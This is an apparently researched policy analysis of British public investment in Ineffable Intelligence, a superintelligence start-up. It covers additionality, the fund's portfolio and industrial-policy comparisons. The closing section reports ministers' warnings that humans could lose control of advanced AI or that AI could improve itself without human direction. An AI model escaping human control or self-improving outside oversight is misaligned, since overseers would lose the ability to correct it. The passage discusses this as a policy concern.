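Public money can also attract other investors. The British Business Bank's *Interim Evaluation of British Patient Capital* (2023), an official study of the subsidiary that made the Ineffable investment, found that 22 of 43 companies believed other investors had come in only because a fund with public backing did. Small investors treat the Bank's checks as a sign of quality, but Sequoia, Google and Nvidia are unlikely to have needed this reassurance about David Silver.

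The timing does not suggest that the state started the fundraising either. Kahn reported that Heather Gorham of Flying Fish, Ineffable's first investor, approached Silver in early 2024, hoping to invest if he ever left DeepMind. By 18 February 2026, Silver was reportedly seeking $1 billion, according to Capacity's *Ex-DeepMind researcher launches AI startup, targeting $1bn funding in London* (2026). While the round was still open, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* cited a Financial Times report that Sequoia was leading it, at a valuation of about $4 billion before the new money.

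The government launched the fund on 16 April and announced the Ineffable deal eleven days later. The valuation had not changed, but the round had grown by about $100 million. The two public investors could account for at most half of that increase.

Officials may have been talking to Silver well before the launch. Kendall said the fund had secured its first two direct investments "in just a couple of months", which would mean it started work on them around February. By then Silver already had a company and a first investor, and had a price in mind.

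### Why Ineffable is in London

Kahn described Ineffable as a London company in January, when he broke the news of Silver's departure from DeepMind. Silver already lived and taught in London, and many of the people he might want to hire worked there.

No public statement by Silver about why he chose London had been found by December 2026. Huang and Lin, writing for the lead investor Sequoia, mention the location without giving a reason. In Google Cloud's June announcement, Silver explained why he had picked Google's computers. The announcement describes London as a good place to attract Europe's best engineers and does not mention the government. Narayan was "delighted" that Silver was working in Britain, but did not claim to have persuaded him.

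Another founder, Ravi Solanki, gave the state more credit. His company, Prima Mente, uses AI to study brain diseases and received public computing time in April. In the UK government press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, Solanki said that this computing, combined with Britain's strength in the life sciences, had "made the UK the right place to work". There is no similar statement for Ineffable, and Solanki's is weak evidence because people quoted in government press releases tend to speak well of the government.

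A better argument is that public support might help keep Ineffable in Britain, for instance by influencing a close decision about where to put its next hundred researchers. Even a small effect could be worth having. If each researcher earned £300,000, the hundred could bring in about £17 million a year in tax. If public support raised the chance that they would be in Britain by five percentage points, the expected gain would be £850,000 a year, or less if some of them would otherwise have worked for another laboratory in London. The five points are only an illustration, because nobody has published evidence of how much such support affects a founder's choice.

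### Free computing, visas and government contracts

The fund advertises several kinds of help that private investors can't easily copy. In theory, the most valuable is up to a million GPU hours per company on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's network of public AI supercomputers.

In mid-October 2026, companies were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, a million hours would cost $2.7 million to $3.5 million (£2.0 million to £2.6 million), or about 0.3% of Ineffable's seed funding. A cluster of 10,000 processors would use a million hours in a little over four days.

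The market price may understate what free computing is worth when processors are hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that a rush for capacity had pushed H100 rental prices up by 40%. A start-up with eight employees might struggle to get capacity. But Nvidia and Google were Ineffable shareholders, and within two months of the announcement the company had an agreement to use one of Google's largest clusters of newer chips.

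There is no public evidence that Ineffable has used any of the state's computers. It was not among the six recipients the government named on 16 April, all of which had applied through an open competition. Sovereign AI included Ineffable among the start-ups it was supporting with supercomputer access, but announced no allocation for it. The application round has since closed, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Public machines might have been useful for early experiments while Ineffable waited for Google's cluster, but neither the company nor the fund has reported using them this way.

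The fund also promised each company in its portfolio ten free visas for foreign researchers, with decisions within a working day. The law firm Lewis Silkin estimates the saving at £3,000 to £14,000 a person, or £30,000 to £140,000 for all ten. Under the Sovereign AI visa scheme, the company pays the fees first, and the fund repays them once the recruit has started a research job in Britain. The speed probably matters more to Ineffable than the money, because a sought-after researcher may accept another offer while waiting for a visa.

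Government contracts could eventually be worth much more than either. A first contract brings a young company revenue and a customer it can show to others. The government has up to £100 million to buy new AI from start-ups and other small companies, which keep the rights to what they develop. The first four challenges concern productivity in the health service, AI for the armed forces, more efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents. But Ineffable has no product, and its research does not closely match any of these challenges, except perhaps the one on computing.

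### What the support cost

At market prices, the computing and visas would have cost at most about £2.8 million, even if Ineffable had used its full allowance. The two investments were probably larger, but the state received shares in return and will lose money only if those shares fall in value.

The state also gave up the chance to invest that money in other companies. The venture funds that British Patient Capital backs typically invest about £5 million per deal, so the Bank's £14.8 million could have paid for about three such deals. Some of those companies might have had no other offer of investment.

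But companies that no other investor will back are often poor investments. The official evaluation found this trade-off among the funds the Bank supports, some of which offered better returns but less additionality, and others the reverse. Some people consulted for the evaluation thought the Bank should put more emphasis on less established fund managers, and the Ineffable investment is nearly the opposite of that approach.

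### Seed capital and growth capital

Critics of the fund's design argue that it addresses the wrong shortage. Travers Smith wrote that Britain's problem "has not been a shortage of seed funding" and that domestic money is scarce at the growth stage. The BVCA agrees, and its *Written evidence from British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association* cites the Bank's own research that American companies receive 1.4 times as much funding as British ones at the late stage. Mullen's *A busier business bank* quotes Leandros Kalisperas, the Bank's chief investment officer, as saying that the best companies need more funding, "especially at the growth stage".

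Ineffable is an unusual case in this debate because it had no shortage of capital, raising as much in its seed round as other companies raise after years of growth. Britain may have lacked domestic investors able to invest that much, but £14.8 million does very little to change that.

Supporters can reply that an early stake gives the state a relationship with the company and perhaps a place in later funding rounds, when a British investor would be more useful. An investor that has followed a company for three years can make a quicker and better-informed offer than a new one. Private venture firms think this way, and it is the strongest part of the case for buying a stake of well under 1%.

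But a place in a later round is useful only if the investor can afford it. If Ineffable raised $3 billion next time, buying 5% of the new shares would cost $150 million (£111 million), more than a fifth of the Sovereign AI programme's budget. The Bank has more money. British Patient Capital started in 2018 with £2.5 billion, although it planned to spread this over ten years and put most of it into other people's funds.

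The European Union is planning a fund closer to the scale required. The Scaleup Europe Fund is to have €5 billion, invest at least €100 million at a time and lead funding rounds, according to Travers Smith. Travers Smith also reports that EQT will manage the fund. EQT's venture arm already owns part of Ineffable.

### What it would take for the Bank to make a profit

The Bank's $20 million bought 0.39% of Ineffable. If later share issues dilute that by 30%, the Bank will own 0.27%. To triple its money, the holding must be worth $60 million, so the whole company must be worth:

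3 × $5.1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.3) = $21.9 billion

That is more than four times the April valuation. The same sum gives the value needed for other outcomes:

| The Bank gets back | No dilution | 30% dilution | 50% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original $20 million | $5.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Three times as much | $15.3 billion | $21.9 billion | $30.6 billion |
| Ten times as much | $51 billion | $72.9 billion | $102 billion |

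A liquidation preference, if the Bank has one, would lower the figures in the top row.

Tripling the money over ten years would be a return of about 11.6% a year, which is respectable but not spectacular for such a risky investment. If Ineffable either reached $21.9 billion or became worthless, the Bank would need a one-in-three chance of success to break even on average. If success brought a tenfold gain instead, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

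A profit would not show that the investment had affected the company. If the Bank turned $20 million into $60 million, taxpayers would gain $40 million that would otherwise have gone to another investor, but the company would have been the same.

### What happened with earlier schemes

The Future Fund shows how far additionality and profit can diverge. The government launched it in May 2020 to help young companies that were struggling to raise money during the pandemic. It offered loans of £125,000 to £5 million to companies that raised at least as much from private investors, and the loans could later turn into shares. According to the British Business Bank (2023), 1,190 companies had qualified for a total of £1.14 billion by the time the scheme closed to applications in January 2021.

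RSM, a consultancy, evaluated the Future Fund for the British Business Bank over three years. In its survey, 70% of recipients said they would have closed within one to three years without the money, according to the Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment*. If they were right, the scheme made a very large difference to whether companies survived. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Taxpayers Lose £400 Million on Covid Startup Rescue Fund* (2025) reported that by March 2025 the portfolio was worth £609 million and had brought in a further £128 million, leaving taxpayers with a loss of about £400 million. The Bank says it is too early to judge the return.

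The 70% figure needs some caution because a company can't really know what it would have done without the loan, and it has little reason to tell a public lender that the money was unnecessary. Recipients increased their fundraising faster than other small companies from 2021 to 2023, but the difference had mostly gone in 2024. Recipients' median turnover grew by more than 20% in both 2023 and 2024, while their employment fell.

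The evaluation of British Patient Capital covered a more ordinary period. SQW, another consultancy, and its partners interviewed 22 managers of funds that the Bank had backed. They also surveyed 48 companies that had received money from those funds, asking what would have happened without the money.

| What the company thought would have happened | Companies |
|---|---|
| Raised the same amount just as quickly | 20 (42%) |
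| Raised the money later | 11 (23%) |
| Raised less | 4 (8%) |
| Raised less, and later | 8 (17%) |
| Probably or definitely raised nothing | 5 (10%) |

Nearly half the companies thought the money had brought them more capital or brought it sooner, which is a real benefit. The report's summary states that "very few" would have raised the same amount in the same time without it, but 20 of the 48 companies thought they would have. The evaluators thought the companies were too optimistic about their chances elsewhere. The fund managers were more likely to think their money had been essential, but they had an interest in thinking so.

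The evaluators also compared supported companies with similar ones that had raised venture capital elsewhere. They estimated that each supported company had created 14 or 15 extra jobs, and that the programme would produce £3.20 of additional economic output for every £1 it cost. The output estimate includes benefits forecast up to 2031. Turnover and valuations grew by the same percentage in both groups, so the supported companies may have gained more in pounds partly because they were bigger to begin with.

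If two-fifths of ordinary start-ups thought they could have done just as well without the public money, the proportion must be far higher among companies whose funding rounds Sequoia is eager to lead. Ineffable might well have thought the same about its own public money.

The Future Fund made loans, and the companies in SQW's survey got their money through venture funds, but British Patient Capital invested in Ineffable directly, as it does in a small number of companies. Future Fund: Breakthrough, a later programme run by British Patient Capital, is a closer precedent. By August 2023 it had invested or committed £111.4 million in 16 companies, alongside £724 million from other investors, according to the British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital Response to the Future Fund*. The public share was about 13%, seven times the Bank's share of Ineffable's round. The research firm Ipsos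 found that the programme was increasing investment in these companies but could be "more catalytic" in leading new rounds; Ineffable's round was led by two American firms.

### What would count as evidence

Narayan said in May that officials would assess the fund on how well it grows and anchors important AI companies, mobilises private capital and strengthens the wider industry, according to Parallel Parliament. He gave no date and did not promise to publish the results. Ministers have been more specific about other funds. The Bank will publish its evaluation of the British Growth Partnership, another of its investment programmes, with an early report within three years (McDougall, 2025, *British Growth Partnership*).

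Judging the Bank's investment in Ineffable by the private capital raised alongside it could greatly overstate what the investment achieved. Ineffable raised up to $54 from others for every $1 from the Bank, while the funds in the British Patient Capital evaluation raised about £5 of private money for every £1 from the state. Ineffable's ratio is up to about ten times as high because the company hardly needed the Bank's money.

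Better evidence probably exists but has not been published. Before approving the investment, the Bank's staff may have recorded what difference they expected it to make. Outsiders know little about how they judge this. When the Subsidy Advice Unit of the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, reviewed a proposed subsidy to the Bank, it asked for more detail on how the Bank tests for additionality in each programme. It would also help to know whether Silver turned down an offer to set up in another country, whether any private investor made its investment conditional on the state's, and how many public GPU hours and visas Ineffable has used.

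With a single company, even good records would leave room for argument, because nobody can know what would have happened without the investment. The fund as a whole is easier to test. It judges applicants for computing time on four criteria, so its records should show which companies narrowly succeeded and which narrowly failed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, later differences in their hiring, fundraising and location would be a fair measure of the effect of the computing time. The fund would have to track the companies it rejected, and it has not said whether it does.

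## How the investment fits British industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action to change which industries a country has or how strong they are. Buying shares in Ineffable was very selective industrial policy, because the state chose a single company. It was also a small part of a larger effort, as ministers committed far more to chips and supercomputers during 2026 than the Sovereign AI fund had to spend on shares.

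### Helping every firm, an industry or one company

Some government support is open to every firm that meets the rules. A biscuit maker designing a better oven can claim research tax relief, as can an AI laboratory, and officials don't have to decide which of them the country needs more. Sector support goes to companies in an industry that officials choose, such as chip design, while company support goes to specific companies they choose.

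If a government divided £100 million equally among Britain's more than five million businesses, each would get less than £20. If it divided the money among only the 5,800 AI companies that Sovereign AI counts in Britain, each would get about £17,000. Ten chosen companies would get £10 million each, which could change what they can do, but the policy would then depend on choosing the right ten.

Ineffable can claim research tax relief, it works in an industry the government has chosen to promote, and two public investors own part of it. The shares differ from a grant because the state may get its money back.

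### From a recommendation to a fund

The idea of a sovereign AI unit comes from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. The last of its 50 recommendations was to create a unit that would work with private companies to give Britain a larger stake in the most advanced AI.

The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, provided up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The unit was to work with the British Business Bank and support "national AI champions". The partnership behind the Ineffable deal was therefore government policy five months before the company existed.

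The government published its Industrial Strategy later the same month. The ten-year plan focuses on eight sectors, including digital and technologies. It gave the Bank a much larger role, raising its total financial capacity to £25.6 billion and setting aside £4 billion of growth capital for the eight sectors. The Bank's £14.8 million investment in Ineffable may have come from that £4 billion, and would make up less than 0.4% of it.

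In November 2025 the government named James Wise as the unit's chair, BusinessCloud reported. It also announced a £100 million scheme to buy chips from British AI hardware companies, according to TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* (2025). The fund opened on 16 April 2026 with an event at the self-driving company Wayve.

The government's reasons for the policy changed. In 2025 ministers mainly wanted national champions and growth. The one-year update to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* lists the fund among the responses to "changing geopolitical realities", alongside other measures for national resilience and security.

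### How much of the £500 million can buy shares

Only part of the fund's £500 million is available for shares. At the launch, the UK government described a £282 million offer to support start-ups' research and development, starting with grants for new datasets and other assets. That offer appears to be part of the £500 million, which would leave £218 million for shares and everything else, including running costs. The government has not published a separate figure for shares.

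The sum is less certain because of a procurement scheme worth about £100 million. The scheme pays companies for research and development, so it is probably part of the £282 million. If it is separate, only £118 million remains.

The October 2026 Budget added money to the fund, but two departments gave different amounts. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives an extra £60 million, to help the fund invest directly in companies. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), published a month later, gives £140 million. In early December the fund's website gave its size as "£600M+", which fits the total with the larger increase (£640 million) but not the smaller (£560 million). The amounts may differ because the larger one includes money for something other than shares.

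| | Before the Budget | With £60 million more | With £140 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that could go on shares | £218 million | £278 million | £358 million |
| Number of £10 million investments | 21 | 27 | 35 |

These are upper limits, and a fund that wants to invest again in its best companies has to hold some money back for later rounds.

### The fund's other companies

By early December 2026 the government had announced that the fund owned shares in eight companies. Young companies usually raise a seed round first, then a Series A, a Series B and so on, and later letters normally mean an older company and a larger sum. The actual amounts the fund invested are secret, so the last column of the table shows how much of each round it would have supplied if it had invested £10 million, its usual maximum.

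| Company and month | What it works on | Round | Other investors include | £10 million as a share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum, April | Software that runs AI across different chips | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Ineffable, April | AI that learns from experience | Seed, $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed, Google, Nvidia, the Bank | 1.2% |
| Isomorphic Labs, May | Drug design | Series B, $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital, Alphabet, MGX, Temasek | 0.6% |
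| CuspAI, July | New materials | Series B, $450 million | Kleiner Perkins, NEA, Bezos Expeditions, Invest-NL | 3% |
| Olix, August | AI chips | At least 100 million (currency not given) | Not published | At most 14% |
| Potential Sciences, November | Chemistry for new medicines | Seed, at least 10 million (currency not given) | Twin Path Ventures, Nauta Capital | Unknown |
| Fractile, November | AI chips | Series C, over £500 million | CapitalG, Lightspeed, Redpoint, the Bank | Under 2% |
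| Agon, November | Testing AI for defence | Series A, $70 million | Northzone, Lakestar, Lux Capital | 19% |

Five of the eight companies were raising at least £100 million or $100 million. CuspAI's round valued it at $2.6 billion, according to UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry* (2026), and the Cabinet Office put Fractile's value at over £5 billion. Olix had raised $220 million earlier in the year, before the fund invested.

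Callosum looks much more like the kind of company a small public fund might be expected to help. It had raised £7.5 million in February, according to UKTN's *First investment from the UK's £500m Sovereign AI fund announced* (2026), so one investment from the fund could have more than doubled that. Potential Sciences is similar. Its founder, Hatem Helal, rewrote quantum chemistry software to run on graphics processors, so the company can calculate how molecules behave and train AI on the results instead of waiting for laboratory experiments. The company also gets time on public supercomputers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

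Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" in which armed forces can test AI before using it in combat. At Agon's $450 million valuation, £10 million would buy 3% of the company, compared with 0.26% of Ineffable. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in technology with both civilian and military uses, joined the same round.

Three of the fund's companies design chips or the software that coordinates them, and three use AI for chemistry, materials or medicine. Ineffable is the only one trying to build a general learning system, so it is the fund's main bet on a new kind of AI model.

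In at least three of its eight investments, the fund is buying shares alongside Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet controls Isomorphic Labs, which began as a spin-out from DeepMind. Google owns part of Ineffable, and CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, invested in Fractile. At the launch, the government had said that backing such companies early would reduce Britain's reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants", of which Alphabet is one.

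Isomorphic is the hardest case to defend. The Stack pointed out the mismatch in its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reported that state funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore also joined the round. Britain was therefore one of three governments buying small stakes in an American company's subsidiary. A supporter could reply that Isomorphic does its research in London, and that a tiny stake gives taxpayers some of the profit from it.

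The UK government's test for a British company is loose enough to include Isomorphic. When it announced the Olix investment, the government said that all the start-ups it supports are "firmly anchored in the UK", meaning that they have their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff in Britain. A company needs to meet only one of these criteria, and none of them concerns ownership.

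### Whether Ineffable's round was early-stage

The fund can invest in almost any round, according to its documents. Its website gives its range as "Pre-Seed to Growth", and the notes to the Ineffable announcement mention early and growth-stage companies. In April, however, Wise said the fund usually invested at seed and Series A, Tech.eu reported.

By the company's age, Ineffable clearly qualifies. An investor who waited for a safer moment would have had to wait years.

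The Ineffable deal fits Sovereign AI's rules on company stage but not its reason for preferring young companies, which is that they are "where our backing can have an outsized impact". A typical seed-stage company is short of money and has few investors to turn to, while Ineffable had more than a billion dollars and some of the best-known investors in the world.

The rest of the portfolio suggests that this investment was part of a deliberate approach. The fund seems willing to take a very small part of a very large round if it considers the company important enough. That may produce good returns, and it lets ministers associate themselves with success. It also means that much of a budget meant to help companies get started is going to companies that have already raised large sums.

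### Supercomputers and chips

Shares are one of the government's smaller tools. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the AI Hardware Plan, worth £1.1 billion. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, described its main parts:

- £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due to start work in 2030, including £400 million for specialised chips
- £120 million for a programme to develop AI hardware
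- £45 million for skills.

Hazell also reported that the British Business Bank would invest up to £150 million in a new hardware fund led by Playground Global, an American venture firm. This would be the Bank's largest investment in any fund and about ten times what it put into Ineffable.

The supercomputer will join AIRR, the public supercomputer network, which had more than 5,500 graphics processors in May and should grow twentyfold by 2030, according to Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026). The fund also promised £250 million of credits for commercial cloud computing.

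In the fund's first three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for a total of 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than the whole network could provide in a year, because its 5,500 processors would supply 48 million hours if they ran continuously. Start-ups also share the network with universities and other users. The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to start-ups. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, since the computing was free.

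Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, named Ineffable among the companies "building on UK infrastructure". This is the best public sign that Ineffable has used the state's computers, although Hazell did not say how much computing time it had used or what for.

### The state as a customer

The government can also help a company by buying from it. Under an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, usually on condition that it works. Donors used this method in 2009 to encourage manufacturers to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

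Britain is now trying it with chips. The £100 million scheme announced in November 2025 had grown to £150 million by the following June. On 6 December 2026 ministers announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, Olix and Lumai, which is developing hardware that computes with light. The machines will go into AIRR, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). An equal split would give each company about £49 million, almost five times the fund's usual maximum investment.

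The department expects the three companies to create 450 jobs, or about £326,000 of orders per job. The government also gets the hardware for this money, which would be a lot to spend on the jobs alone.

A separate £100 million scheme is for companies that want to sell AI to public services. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or cash reserves of larger rivals, so the scheme can pay them upfront. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reports that the original plan was for contracts of up to £5 million each, lasting one to two years. The government expects to have the right to use whatever the companies develop.

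Ineffable has nothing to sell yet, so money and computing are the only substantial help it can use. This is a reasonable argument for an equity investment in Ineffable, but it does not address the objection that the company already had plenty of equity funding.

### The case for choosing companies

Economists' usual argument for supporting research is that its benefits spread beyond the company that pays for it. A laboratory trains people who leave and start other companies, but its shareholders earn nothing from those companies. Private investors therefore tend to spend less on research than is best for the country. DeepMind is a good example of how the benefits spread, because its former staff founded both Ineffable and Cursive, which was among the companies that received public computing time in April. But this is mainly an argument for supporting research in general, and officials can't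 use it to decide which company to choose.

The argument for choosing a few companies is that training an advanced AI system takes a large amount of money and computing in one place, so support spread over thousands of companies might help none of them enough. Kendall (2026) made the political case at the fund's launch, saying in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* that the government believed in "an active state" and could offer companies visas, computing and legal help along with money.

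The fund cites TSMC and Moderna as companies that early government support helped to succeed. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Moderna developed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines. Both benefited greatly from public help, but it was very different from the British investment in Ineffable. Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, along with engineers and technology from a public laboratory. The American government paid for some of Moderna's research, and later for trials and vaccine doses, without buying its shares. The British chip contracts resemble these examples much more closely than a stake of less than 1% does.

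Success stories also leave out government-backed companies that failed. Judging the policy would require knowing what happened to every company that received support.

### The case against

#### Officials may choose badly

The British state's past investments in companies include some discouraging precedents. Governments put large sums into the carmakers British Leyland and DeLorean, and neither survived as a national champion. The chip company Inmos is a closer comparison. The state founded it in 1978 with £50 million, and a later government sold it in 1984 to the British company Thorn EMI, which sold it to a French-Italian group in 1989.

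Inmos failed as a national champion, but its engineers helped to make Bristol a centre of chip design, where both Fractile and Olix now have offices. This suggests that a policy can help an industry even if the company it backed fails, as long as the engineers stay.

The fund tries to avoid picking poor companies by investing alongside private firms on the same terms. This is a sensible protection, because Sequoia or Kleiner Perkins would lose far more than the state if they were wrong. But it also steers the fund towards companies that would have raised the money anyway. Ineffable was therefore an easy investment to defend, though one where the state would struggle to add much.

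#### Insiders may benefit

Selective support rewards companies that are good at getting officials' attention. Britain's AI industry is small, and the people best qualified to run the fund have worked with many of the founders who might apply. Their friendships and old investments within the industry are a more likely problem here than ministers who want a factory in their constituency. Kendall said the investment committee would make its choices "free from political interference", but that only protects it from the ministers.

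Open competition is a better protection. The fund chose its first computing recipients through a public call. Bids to its grants programme must score at least four out of five for feasibility, impact, governance and value for money, according to DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*. Share purchases can't easily work this way, because a founder closing a funding round won't wait for a competition. But the fund could publish its reasons after each investment without revealing the price.

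The government can also become too attached to the companies it has chosen. It is now a shareholder in Fractile and Olix, as well as their customer, and has praised both in press releases. If one of their chips disappoints, officials will have to decide whether to buy it anyway. The risk is smaller with Ineffable because the government buys nothing from it.

#### The money might do more elsewhere

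The 67 million GPU hours that start-ups requested would cost about £136 million at October's H100 rental price, well under the £218 million that was probably available for shares. The fund could have used that money to meet every request, including those from companies no investor had heard of. But computing time is gone once a company has used it, while shares may earn back their cost and pay for later investments.

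Others want the government to focus more on demand. In a letter to Andy Burnham, the campaign group Article 19 (2026) called on the government to use its own purchases as industrial policy, and argued that it had largely neglected to do so. ai@cam suggested that public bodies assess whether each AI purchase builds British capability or deepens dependence, and that British companies could prove their products in the health service and regulated industries. It also wanted competition policy to stop large suppliers from locking customers in.

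Darling cites the competition regulator's finding that restrictive software licensing in cloud computing costs Britain at least £500 million a year in overcharges. If that is right, fixing the problem would save as much each year as the fund's entire original budget, without officials having to choose which companies to back.

Buying British can leave a hospital with a worse product. It works best where a British company already has something nearly good enough, as Fractile and Olix might. The government has now adopted much of this advice for chips.

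### France and the United States

France has supported Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models, in several ways. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, joined Mistral's €105 million seed round in 2023, two months after the company began. President Emmanuel Macron later urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models. Darling cites France as an example for Britain, noting that France also plans to move 200,000 civil servants from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to a French alternative by 2027.

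Bpifrance's small stake in Mistral resembles the British stake in Ineffable. The main difference is that Mistral had products within months, so the French state could also become a customer. Public investment also did not determine who would own Mistral. Its largest investor in 2025 was the Dutch company ASML, which invested €1.3 billion.

Some evidence suggests that French purchasing policy works. Darling cites a Harvard Business School study that associated France's preference for open-source software with a rise of 9% to 18% a year in new technology companies. But the study concerned software that anyone can use and modify, so it is stronger evidence for helping an industry than for helping Mistral.

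The American government went much further with Intel, the troubled chip maker. In August 2025 it agreed to buy a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, which was below the market price. It paid with money it had already promised Intel in grants and other awards. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

Under the deal, the US government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. A sale of the factories could therefore be expensive for the other shareholders. The government has no veto, but this gives Intel a financial reason to keep the part of the business the government cares about.

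Britain could have asked Ineffable for something similar, such as the right to buy more shares cheaply if most of the researchers left the country. No such right is known to exist. But Intel was losing money and had grants at stake, so it had more reason than Silver to accept conditions.

### What changed under Andy Burnham

Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. Before Burnham took office, according to UnHerd (2026), an unnamed adviser told the Financial Times that his team would "revamp" AI strategy and move away from a "US-centric model". UnHerd doubted that Britain had an alternative to the US. Darling welcomed the reported change as a chance to build real British alternatives. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, found that Burnham's team did not regard AI as a priority in itself.

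The first changes were to departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out how Burnham divided the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

- The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute.
- A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would direct strategy.
- An enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science and innovation, with closer links to the British Business Bank.

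The announcement did not mention the fund, but the Cabinet Office has led the fund's press releases since August. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister and now attends cabinet, working across the Cabinet Office and the business department. Patrick Vallance left his job as science minister in July and was chairing the taskforce by November.

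Burnham presented the changes as part of a "coordinated national industrial strategy", according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*. But Dunlop argued that they would make coordination harder, because the AI minister previously had one department supporting him and now has responsibilities in two. Dunlop's concern seems justified for Ineffable. Its two public investors still answer to different parts of government, although the business department is closer to the Bank than the old technology department was.

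The same reorganisation moved the unit that examines foreign takeovers from the Cabinet Office to the business department. If an American company tried to buy Ineffable, officials in the business department would review the bid, while the fund, which is under a different department, would decide whether to sell its shares.

The October Budget made the new government's priorities clearer. John Healey, the chancellor, announced more than £700 million for AI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists safety and security measures that add up to about £480 million, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million to guard against biological threats. By the Treasury's figure, the fund's extra money was less than a tenth of the package.

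Under the Budget, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million of credits for using their models at the new biosecurity laboratory. Healey's plans combine British investments with continued use of American AI, much as Starmer's did, although Healey called his a "distinctively British approach".

The fund has changed less than early reports of a reset suggested. It gained a sixth area of interest, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots and the use of AI in factories and energy. This fits the government's emphasis on "reindustrialisation". The fund still usually invests £1 million to £10 million and still promises founders market terms. It bought shares in at least four companies after Burnham took office, three of them in November.

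## The state as investor in superintelligence research and as its overseer

The British government part-owns Ineffable Intelligence, a company trying to build superintelligence, and also warns that people could lose control of advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute has no legal power over Ineffable, and Britain has no law written to govern this kind of research.

### What "superintelligence" means here

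"Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In its April release, the British Business Bank called Ineffable an "AI superintelligence company" and explained the term by describing Silver's route to it, a superlearner that can discover "all knowledge" from its own experience.

In its release about the deal, the UK government referred to "self-learning AI" and did not use the word "superintelligence". Both terms could describe the same machine, but "self-learning AI" sounds like a research tool. Someone who read only the government's release would not know that the state was investing in a technology some MPs want to ban.

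Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 3 December 2025 that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Less than five months later, he welcomed Silver's company with "the full support of the British state". The two statements are consistent only if taking superintelligence seriously can include helping to build it.

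### Kendall on a pause and Burnham on control

The day after the government announced the investment, Kendall said at RUSI that pausing AI would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that other countries would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage.

The campaign group PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wants an international agreement, not a pause by Britain alone. The agreement would pause only the most powerful systems until there is clear consensus that developers can build them safely. Kendall's argument is strong against a unilateral pause but much weaker against one that also binds Britain's rivals.

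Andy Burnham took a different tone on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, and warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

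- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept from bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He did not call for a pause.

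Kendall's and Burnham's positions don't formally conflict. Kendall opposed stopping, Burnham wants common rules, and both have supported British AI companies. Their positions would conflict if a company were about to build a system that nobody could show to be controllable. Burnham's principle would require the company to wait, but by Kendall's argument, waiting would give other countries an advantage.

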